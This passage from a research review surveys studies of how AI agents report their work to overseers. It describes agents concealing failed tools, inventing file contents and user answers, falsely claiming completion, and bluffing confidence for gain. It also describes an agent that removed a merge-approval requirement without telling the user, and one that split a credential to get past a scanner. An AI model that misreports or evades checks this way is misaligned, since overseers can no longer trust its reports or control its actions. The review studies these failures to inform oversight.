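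Agents that worked more thoroughly did not report more candidly. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to share the review among helper agents or forbade it. Agents with helpers opened more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these lead agents may not have known about the gap, since an agent can pass on a helper's claim without checking it.

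These rates come from only five jobs, which the researchers designed to require thorough reading because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents mislead in ordinary work. They show that agents can fail to disclose gaps even when the experimenters can identify no penalty for doing so, though training may have rewarded agents for appearing to finish.

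### When a tool or file fails

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and made the tasks impossible to do as asked by breaking a tool or supplying the wrong file. An agent passed if it mentioned the problem or disclosed where its answer had come from. It passed even if it only hinted, inside a file it had invented, that the contents were not real.

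| What went wrong | What counted as a failure to report | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | Answering without mentioning it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answering without mentioning it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file would not open, but a similar one would | Using the similar file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
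| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Not reporting that it was missing | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the last two conditions, some agents wrote a file themselves, saved it under the requested name and let the user believe they had downloaded it. They did this in 22% of tasks when the download tool was missing and in 45% when the file did not exist. GPT-5 never did this when the file did not exist, because it always labelled what it had invented.

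Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the report make the work look more successful than the record shows, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Some of their results suggest more ordinary causes. Many of the tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one choice from a list, which can leave an agent no room to mention a broken tool. When the researchers removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points.

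Telling the same three models not to guess or simulate, and to report anything abnormal promptly, also reduced unreported failures, from 64% to 25% for one model, from 78% to 30% for another and from 83% to 50% for the third. Removing the follow-up task from two-part jobs made two of the models more likely to report a failed download but had little effect on the other. Removing hints about what the file contained barely changed how often agents invented its contents.

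An agent may also not recognise that a tool has failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply marked the call as failed. Adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the agent a name for the failure cut dishonest answers to roughly a tenth. Unclear failure signals cannot fully explain Guo and colleagues' results, though, because many of their broken tools returned error messages and the agents answered anyway.

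### Tags that tell a program whether to continue

Many agents report to a program that simply acts on what they send, whereas a person could question a doubtful report. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) looked at 17 widely used frameworks for running agents and found that in 13 of them, a signal from the model determines whether work continues. In one of their runs, a customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but reported that it was done, and the program stopped.

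To find out when such signals go wrong, Wang and colleagues adapted an existing test in which agents solve a simulated customer's telephone and internet problems. They required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags showing the stage of the task: it was still gathering information, it was ready to act but had changed nothing, it had changed something but work remained, or nothing remained to be done. They worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment, before they looked at the agent's choice.

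Seven of the eleven models that completed the full set of tasks supplied a tag at least 93% of the time, and the other four did so at most 10% of the time. Most of those that did report were accurate before they had acted, lost accuracy once work was under way, and recovered when the task was finished. The newest models were accurate in mid-task but often failed to report that they had finished. Four generations of OpenAI's models show the change:

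| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

GPT-5.6 Sol often wrapped its replies in a data format that the scoring program could not read, and GPT-6 Astra always did. The last two rows of the table are based on the contents of the replies, regardless of the wrapper. If the program had required the exact format, it would have received no usable report from GPT-6 Astra at any stage.

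Among the models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest claimed completion too soon. An outdated tag understates the agent's progress, which can mislead an overseer who is deciding whether to step in. If the billing agent reports that it is ready to act when it has already moved half of the records, the engineer may cancel the migration thinking that nothing has changed. Asking for reports more often would not help much, because the errors cluster within runs. In about two thirds of the GPT-4.1 runs with at least two mid-task reports, every mid-task report was wrong.

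The newest models' errors at completion seem to come from caution about what "completed" means. In tasks that the agent itself could resolve, GPT-6 Astra had 42 opportunities to report completion before the customer said something like "thanks" or "it works", and it never did. Wang and colleagues detected such remarks by keyword and did not vary them, so they can't conclude that the missing confirmation caused the delay.

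### Reports that never arrive

The experimenters could not choose when a report was due in natural conversations, so they built a second test, StageIF, from 12 scripted office and customer-support tasks. In one, an agent has to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has been moved, when the agent should state what comes next and add the tag for unfinished work. The agent might instead omit the tag, garble it, choose the wrong one, or send the notifications without reporting at all.

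Six of the seven models in the main comparison did significantly worse before the end of the task than at the end. One was correct 98% of the time once the task was finished and 3% of the time after the first of two steps. Wrong tags explain little of this. At the two points where the agent had an action available or pending, the seven models responded as follows, with and without a reminder at the end of the prompt:

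| Response | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Used a tool instead of reporting | 48% | 50% |
| Replied but left out the tag | 25% | 17% |
| Garbled the tag | 11% | 14% |
| Gave the wrong stage | about 4% | about 5% |
| Reported correctly | 11% | 14% |

Thus, about half of the responses contained no report because the agent kept working. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which agents had to resolve a conflict between two sources of instructions. They did so by calling a tool in 887 runs, and in 98.8% of those they wrote no text alongside the call. The user learned nothing about the conflict, but these agents were not choosing between a candid message and a misleading one.

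The models in StageIF could usually identify the stage when that was all they had to do. In a related check on replies that had left out the tag, models answered a separate question about the stage correctly 98% of the time, though the correct answer was always that the agent needed more information. Putting the true stage in the prompt hardly improved reporting. Models also signed off at the very end of a task 99% of the time when required to, but they did not reliably stop to report while they still had work to do.

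Experiments on disclosure among people showed that an overseer should be suspicious of silence. With agents like these, a strict version of that policy ends many runs early. Wang and colleagues ran complete tasks under a rule that ended the session whenever a reply to the user lacked a tag. Missing tags ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. Agents finished 40.8% of their tasks under this rule, compared with 53.8% in a set-up that asked for no tags and handed control back whenever the agent stopped using tools. They finished 81.1% when the program itself tracked progress and prompted them to continue with default values. The set-ups also differed in their instructions, so the gaps can't be attributed to the stopping rules alone. Two of the eight models accounted for most of the sessions lost to missing tags.

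### After a handover

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments is closely related to intervention. They stopped nine models at the same point in the scripted tasks, with one step done and another pending, so the correct tag was the one for unfinished work. In one version, the agent was responsible for the pending step and still had the tool for it. In the other, the experimenters withdrew the tool and added a note that another system would handle the step.

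| | Agent keeps the step | Another system takes the step |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that contained a report | 30.7% | 75.8% |
| Responses that falsely reported completion | 6.2% | 64.4% |
| False completion as a share of reports | about 20% | 85% |

The user's task was equally unfinished in both versions. False completion rose for all nine models, by 9 to 88 percentage points. Part of the rise came from agents reporting more often, since they no longer had the tool to use instead. But if a fifth of their reports had still been false, more frequent reporting would have raised false completion only to about 15%, so the handover also changed what agents reported.

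A follow-up with eight models independently varied whether the agent had the tool, who was responsible for the step, and whether the feedback suggested a problem or a success. Withdrawing the tool had the most consistent effect. Under all three sets of wording, it made every model report more often and falsely report completion more often. It also raised the share of correct responses by 0.3 to 18.7 points, because some of the extra reports carried the right tag. Reassigning the step also increased reporting and false reports of completion, but it made some models' responses more accurate overall and others' less accurate. The feedback had no consistent effect.

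The experiment gives little support to a strategic reading of the result. An agent that loses the rest of its task might claim completion to get credit for the whole, or because training taught it that tasks reported as complete are rewarded more. But the handover had already happened when the agent reported, and no tag could have prevented or reversed it. The billing agent, by contrast, withholds information because its report may determine whether it keeps the task.

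The innocent explanation is that the agent counts only its own share of the job. It has moved the meeting and someone else will send the notifications, so as it sees things, it has nothing left to do. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, and the tags made this misunderstanding easier because none of the four meant "unfinished, but I cannot go on". The tag for unfinished work ended in the word "continue", which fits badly when the agent has lost the tool it needs to continue.

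Models do not always judge completion by their own share of the work, however. In some tasks in the customer-service test, the correct final step was to transfer the customer to a person. After the transfer, GPT-6 Astra had done everything required of it, but it did not report completion at any of the 18 points where it should have. It seems to have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. The handover experiment used other models and scripted histories, so the two results don't conflict, but an overseer can't assume that agents mean the same thing by "done" as she does.

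Asking the agent again may not expose the misunderstanding. In another check, six models were asked again about unfinished tasks they had reported as complete, and they gave the same answer all 820 times. An overseer could instead ask separately whether the agent's part is finished and whether the user's whole task is. Answering yes to the first question and no to the second would support the innocent reading, while answering yes to both would weaken it. Wang and colleagues did not try this. Until someone does, an engineer who has reassigned part of a migration should check the records before she treats "completed" as a reason to stop.

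### Inability and incentive

An agent may report badly because it doesn't know what happened, because it knows but doesn't produce the right report, or because it benefits from reporting something else. Better error signals may solve the first problem, and a clearer request for a report may solve the second. A gentler takeover rule would help only with the third. An honest mistake can make a report false, but *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also make a correct claim that conflicts with its own judgement. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) treats knowing about an error, finding it and admitting it as distinct abilities.

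Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested separately whether a model could detect missing results and whether it would report them. The model received logs of an agent's work in which a broad search had never returned its results, followed by a question that only those results could answer. When asked directly whether any results were missing, the model said yes for all 110 logs. Every log had a missing result, so a model that always said yes would have passed too. When the model was asked only the original question, it used the older, narrower results and didn't mention the gap in 73 of 100 cases.

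Adding "Be honest in your response" reduced those omissions to 9 of 100, but in 83 cases the model mentioned the gap and still answered from the old results. Rocchia also asked for a structured record with a section for unresolved matters. In about 70 of 100 cases, the model declared that nothing was unresolved, and it never used the record to disclose a gap that it had left out of the accompanying answer.

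When a model leaves a fact out of its report but can give it in answer to a direct question, this shows that the model can find the fact, but not that it gains by omitting it. The direct question also tells the model what to look for, while a general request for an answer does not. The large effect of a short honesty instruction suggests that many omissions depend on what the model thinks the user wants.

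To study incentives, an experimenter has to control what the agent gains. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti did this in *The Confidence Game* (2026) with a model of delegation. An agent learns its chance of success and reports high or low confidence, and a user then decides whether to hire it or do the task herself. If finished work is worth 10 to her, her own effort costs 5 and the agent's fee is 2, she is better off hiring the agent when its chance of success exceeds 0.7. The agent collects the fee whether or not it succeeds, but a failure may harm its reputation.

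Arghal and colleagues prove that consistently honest reports cannot be an equilibrium in the two-round version of the game. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so a bluff would not harm the agent's reputation. An agent that cares enough about the present fee would then do best to exaggerate.

They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so ignorance could not explain any exaggeration. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, and the incentive made its reports both less accurate and less informative. The researchers calculated that this way of reporting destroyed 68% of what the user could have gained from delegation. Most of that loss came from information that the reports no longer contained,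 so even a user who understood the agent's incentive could not recover it.

The model tended to underestimate how likely the user was to hire it and how secure its reputation was, and it bluffed less than the theory predicts in cases where full exaggeration would benefit it. An overseer's rule may therefore affect reports more through what the agent expects her to do than through what she does. The game shows that a finished model can distort a report to win a task, but it gave the model a clear stake in being hired, and agents in ordinary use may not have one.

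### The missing test of overseers' responses

No published experiment appears to have changed only how strongly an overseer responds to a finished agent's reports. *The Confidence Game*, by Arghal and colleagues, comes closest, because a confident report leads the user to delegate. But it varied the agent's reputation and how much the agent valued the future, not how severely the user responded to the same report. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on stakes, described earlier, did not measure reporting separately.

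Other experiments keep the overseer constant or have no overseer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives models the same failed tool call under three different reporting instructions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) varies how confident a model must be before it answers, but nobody takes over when it declines to answer. In Wang and colleagues' handover experiment, someone took over before the report.

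The existing tests therefore can't show whether the prospect of a takeover makes finished agents report less, how frequent takeovers would have to be before agents stopped reporting honestly, or whether they would tell a gentler overseer more. In OverclaimBench, four in five incomplete reviews misled the user even though the agents faced no takeover. If most of those misleading reports came from habit or a misunderstanding of the request, responding more gently to bad news would change little.

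An experimenter could adapt OverclaimBench to test whether agents admit more gaps when they expect a different response from the user. She could tell some agents that a user who learns of a gap will give them more time, others that the user will only note it, and others that the user will give the review to another agent. Agents now admit about 20% of their gaps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, the experiment would need roughly 270 incomplete reviews in each group, if the runs were independent. That is feasible, since Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 reviews for their experiment on helper agents alone.

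The rule might also change how many files agents read, and then incomplete reviews under different rules would not be comparable. To avoid this, she could give every agent the same record of a half-finished review and vary only the rule stated before it writes its report, much as StageIF stops every model at the same point in a script. She should also include some finished reviews, because a rule that gives extra time to agents that admit gaps might lead them to report gaps that do not exist.

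## Agents and their overseers in everyday use

In tests, researchers choose the task and keep their own record of what happened. Records of ordinary work are messier, but they show how agents report to people who need the result and how those people respond. Most of these records come from programming, because some developers publish logs of their conversations with coding agents.

### False reports that developers caught

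In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common, and one episode could involve several kinds of failure.

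In a typical case, the agent said a feature worked or a test had passed, and the developer contradicted it in the next message. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent claimed to have met a condition the developer had set, although the conversation showed that it had not.

The 22.58% of failures that involved false reports comes to about 3,600 failures, or roughly one for every six sessions. Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures became rarer per user message, but the share that involved false reports grew. Part of that growth may come from command-line sessions becoming more frequent in the later months, since false reports were more common with agents run from a command line (26.66% of failures) than with agents built into a code editor (20.36%). The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

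Model developers have also found false reports. Smyth and colleagues cite several 2026 system cards, the safety documents that companies publish about their models. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and in one of them Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helper agents' claims to users without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

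### What the labels miss

Tang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, for the labelling. It first extracted 29,896 possible episodes, then checked each against its evidence and rejected nearly half. In an early sample, the researchers had found that it faulted agents whose developers had expressed no dissatisfaction. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model's labels for the kind of failure matched the experts' in 84% of a further sample. The model was worse at identifying causes and could not determine one for almost half of the false reports. The study therefore doesn't show how many of these agents knew that their reports were false.

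The method also depends on developers noticing and complaining. If a developer believes a false report, or fixes the problem without commenting, the log contains no objection and the researchers don't count an episode. An agent that withheld bad news without being caught would look the same in these data as an agent that had no bad news to report.

Other researchers avoided this dependence on complaints by comparing agents' claims with the evidence in the log. They had Claude Opus 5 check 8,600 coding sessions for overselling, meaning messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than it was. They counted a claim as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate one.

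Overselling took three forms. An agent might express certainty about something it had not verified, such as a web page it could not view. It might claim success and leave out errors its tools had returned. Or it might invent work. One agent asked a user sixteen questions, and a faulty tool returned empty answers to all of them. The agent made up the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

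The researchers found severe overselling, meaning it was blatant or had serious consequences such as untested code going live, in 1.8% of sessions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict before the researchers accepted it. The 1.8% can't be compared with Tang and colleagues' 22.58%, which is a share of failures of every severity, not of sessions. The two studies also use some of the same public logs, so they are not fully independent.

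In one session in the second study, an agent clearly withheld information from the user. The agent needed another person's approval to merge its changes into the main version of a project. It removed the requirement, merged the changes and put the requirement back. It truthfully told the user that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging, but it didn't mention removing the approval requirement, which was the fact most likely to make the user step in.

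The researchers classed this as evading oversight and found severe cases in 1.9% of the public sessions, though almost half of those cases came from one user. Agents often justified skipping a check as pragmatic, especially for small changes. This suggests they acted more out of impatience with procedure than to keep a task the overseer might take away. The researchers also found omissions harder to detect than false claims, because the judge has to search the whole session for something the agent should have mentioned, so their rates are a poor guide to how often agents withhold information.

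### How often people step in

In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the work that follows it. In another 45.7%, they objected to the agent's output by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, even though about one turn in a thousand lasted nearly an hour or longer.

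In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the conversation showed how a problem was resolved in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, which is a much milder response than taking over. The developer announced a takeover in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. Takeovers are probably more common than this, since developers can edit the code without telling the agent. Still, when an agent's failure came to light and the log shows the outcome, the agent usually got another attempt, so the engineer in the billing example, who takes over every time, seems stricter than most of these developers.

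These figures cover all turns, whatever the agent had reported, so none of them gives the *q* of the billing example, the share of honest reports of trouble that lead to a takeover. To estimate *q*, researchers would have to pick out the turns in which an agent disclosed trouble and see how often the user then took over. No published analysis appears to have done this.

A finding that agents disclose less to developers who interrupt often would show only a correlation, because developers decide for themselves when to step in. Frequent interruptions might make an agent less forthcoming, but a developer might also interrupt often because the agent hides problems, and a difficult project could cause both. Tang and colleagues found that 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with a failure in the same project also had a failure, compared with 33.6% of other sessions. Those sessions shared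 the same code and often the same developer, so the difference doesn't show that the first failure, or the developer's response to it, caused the second. None of these field studies randomly assigned intervention policies to overseers, so they can't show how a policy changes what agents report.

Users seem to complain more about agents that act without asking than about agents that ask. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents that had not behaved as their users expected. Among 6,623 such accounts, 276 described an agent that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 described one that asked needlessly. People post about what annoys or alarms them, so these numbers do not show how often either happens.

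Agents that can work for longer may return to the user less often. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model built to work autonomously for long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often looked for a way around those limits. In one case a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It explained this in its comments to the user. An agent can therefore evade a safeguard without withholding information, and an overseer who read this agent's comments would have learned what the scanner had missed.

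### What people notice when they check

The penalty for silence depends on how likely the overseer is to find out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent's work. They gave each of 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

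Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. The success rate on hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%, but average confidence barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09. An overseer's feeling that the work is fine is therefore weak evidence that it is. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Those who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

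Most of the misses did not come from failing to check at all:

| How far participants got | Tasks with a hidden defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a test. The largest drop was between running any check and running one that could expose the defect. In one task, for example, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

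An agent's report could have supplied that idea by mentioning that it had not tested refunds. Executives sometimes ignore such warnings, but these participants received none. The experiment did not vary what the agent disclosed, so it can't show how much such a warning would have helped.

People were more alert just after a failure they could see. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Just six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the chance of discovering an agent's silence fell in the same way, the highest safe share of takeovers in the billing example would drop from 83% just after a visible failure to 15% after one correct task. An engineer who never changed her takeover rule could then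 lose honest reports by becoming less watchful.

### After a failure

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each read five scenarios in which an agent failed, and said whether this had happened to them, how serious it was and how willing they would be to delegate again. People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who had only imagined it. They were also more willing to delegate again, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

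This doesn't show that failures make people more trusting. The researchers recruited people who used agents often, so anyone who had given up on them after a bad experience was unlikely to take part. They also asked participants about their willingness but did not observe their behavior. Memory is also a problem, because before reading the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind that had happened to them.

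The failures participants considered most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice, including agents reporting actions they had never taken. In the longer term, participants said they would respond to misrepresentation with more manual checks and to overstepping by restricting what the agent was allowed to do. After an agent exceeded its instructions, one participant began routinely reading the code changes instead of the agent's summary.

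These responses affect an agent's incentives differently. More checking favours honest reports, as in the billing example. Restrictions also favour honesty if the user found the problem independently, because they make being caught worse for the agent. But if the user restricts an agent because it admitted overstepping, the restriction penalises the admission. The survey had no question about how people learned of the failures, so it can't show whether restrictions more often follow independent discovery or an admission.

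### Interventions as training data

Developers could also use human interventions as data. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) propose treating each intervention as a label that marks where a model's internal computation went wrong, then judging a repair by how much less often the overseer has to step in.

The experiment used a very simple task. For example, a user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent must either act or ask a question. Many models asked which draft the user meant even when only one was addressed to Sam. A fixed rule based on the right answer stood in for a human overseer and marked each needless question as an intervention.

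From these labels, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question. They trained another, on the known answers, to read whether the model internally represented the request as clear. If the request registered as clear and the model was about to ask anyway, they altered its internal activity at that point so that it would act. They evaluated one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a simulated overseer that watched only some of the episodes and tended to watch less as its trust grew. In three runs of 200 new requests each, the results were:

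| Run | Interventions before | Interventions after | All failures before | All failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 9 | 91 | 24 |
| 2 | 65 | 0 | 86 | 17 |
| 3 | 72 | 2 | 95 | 16 |

Interventions fell by 87–100%, but failures fell by only 74–83%. In the second run, the model still failed 17 times, but the overseer never stepped in. The overseer was not watching when the model failed, and the model had hidden nothing.

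An agent can lower its intervention count by needing less help or by revealing less to the overseer. Revealing less does not lower the count of all failures, because that count compares what the agent did with the known right answer in every episode, watched or not. An independent person also judged a sample of 60 episodes without knowing which had received the repair. In those judgments the need to intervene fell by 81%, close to the 87% that the automatic rule gave.

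Zavattari and colleagues also counted legitimate questions, those the model asked when a request really was ambiguous. These fell by only 2 to 4 out of about 93 in the three runs. When the researchers tried to train the repair into the weights instead, they could see from this count that one edited model, gemma-2-2b, had stopped asking questions altogether and acted on all 100 ambiguous requests. An overseer who stepped in only when the model asked for help would never have stepped in, and would have recorded a perfect score.

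Both safeguards require someone to know the right answer for every episode, which is easy in a test with three items to choose from but rare in deployment. A company that used real interventions would have to audit some sessions in which nobody stepped in. It would also have to decide which mistakes matter most, because the researchers' measure gives a needless question the same weight as an unwarranted action, which can do far more damage. The model in this experiment asked questions but did not report trouble, so the effect of such training on status reports is unknown.

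*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that turns real coding sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, measures both how much correction an agent needs and the correctness of its final code. Agents that needed more correction tended to perform worse. Because the code is scored separately, an agent that avoided correction by hiding a failure would still lose marks. A developer who compared models by correction count alone would miss such failures and might favour the model that reported the least.

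### Stepping in by mistake

An overseer who acts on a report will sometimes stop work that would have succeeded. Researchers can't tell from field logs how often this happens, because nobody sees what the agent would have done if it had continued. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that many had ended when the user interrupted the agent before it had produced anything useful, though some of those agents might have recovered.

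*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) made the comparison possible by replaying simulated work. Its agents handled refunds, orders and stock for an invented online shop. Five AI models supervised recorded runs without knowing how they ended. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund, a supervisor could let the agent proceed or, at most once per run, replace the step with another. The researchers then restored the shop to its state at that moment and let the same agent continue, five times from the supervisor's step and five times from the agent's own.

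The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, which raised the agents' success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They also stepped in on some of the 25 runs that were heading for success, with one supervisor doing so once and another eight times. On average these mistaken interventions did no harm, changing the success rate by between 0.0 and +0.8 points. For the supervisor that stepped in eight times, the effect was one extra success in 40 continuations. In most of the mistaken interventions, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent went on to finish the task.

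The successful runs were unusually robust, because Canale and Soulis kept only those in which the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted. Runs with less certain outcomes might suffer more from an interruption. The researchers also assumed, without measuring it, a 5-point penalty for the disruption caused by each intervention.

The mistaken takeovers interrupted agents that were likely to succeed. As in the billing example, these agents have the most to lose by reporting a small worry. The supervisors in this experiment changed only one step and then returned control. If such a correction doesn't change an agent's chance of success, the agent loses almost nothing by reporting the worry. However, the supervisors read the agents' actions, and the agents had no chance to report or withhold anything in response to being supervised.

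The monitor for OpenAI's long-running model intervenes just as mildly. Like the OpenAI monitor described in the first section, it pauses the work and lets the user resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious. It has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. OpenAI gives no figures on how many pauses were mistaken or on whether the model's comments to users became less candid once the pauses began.
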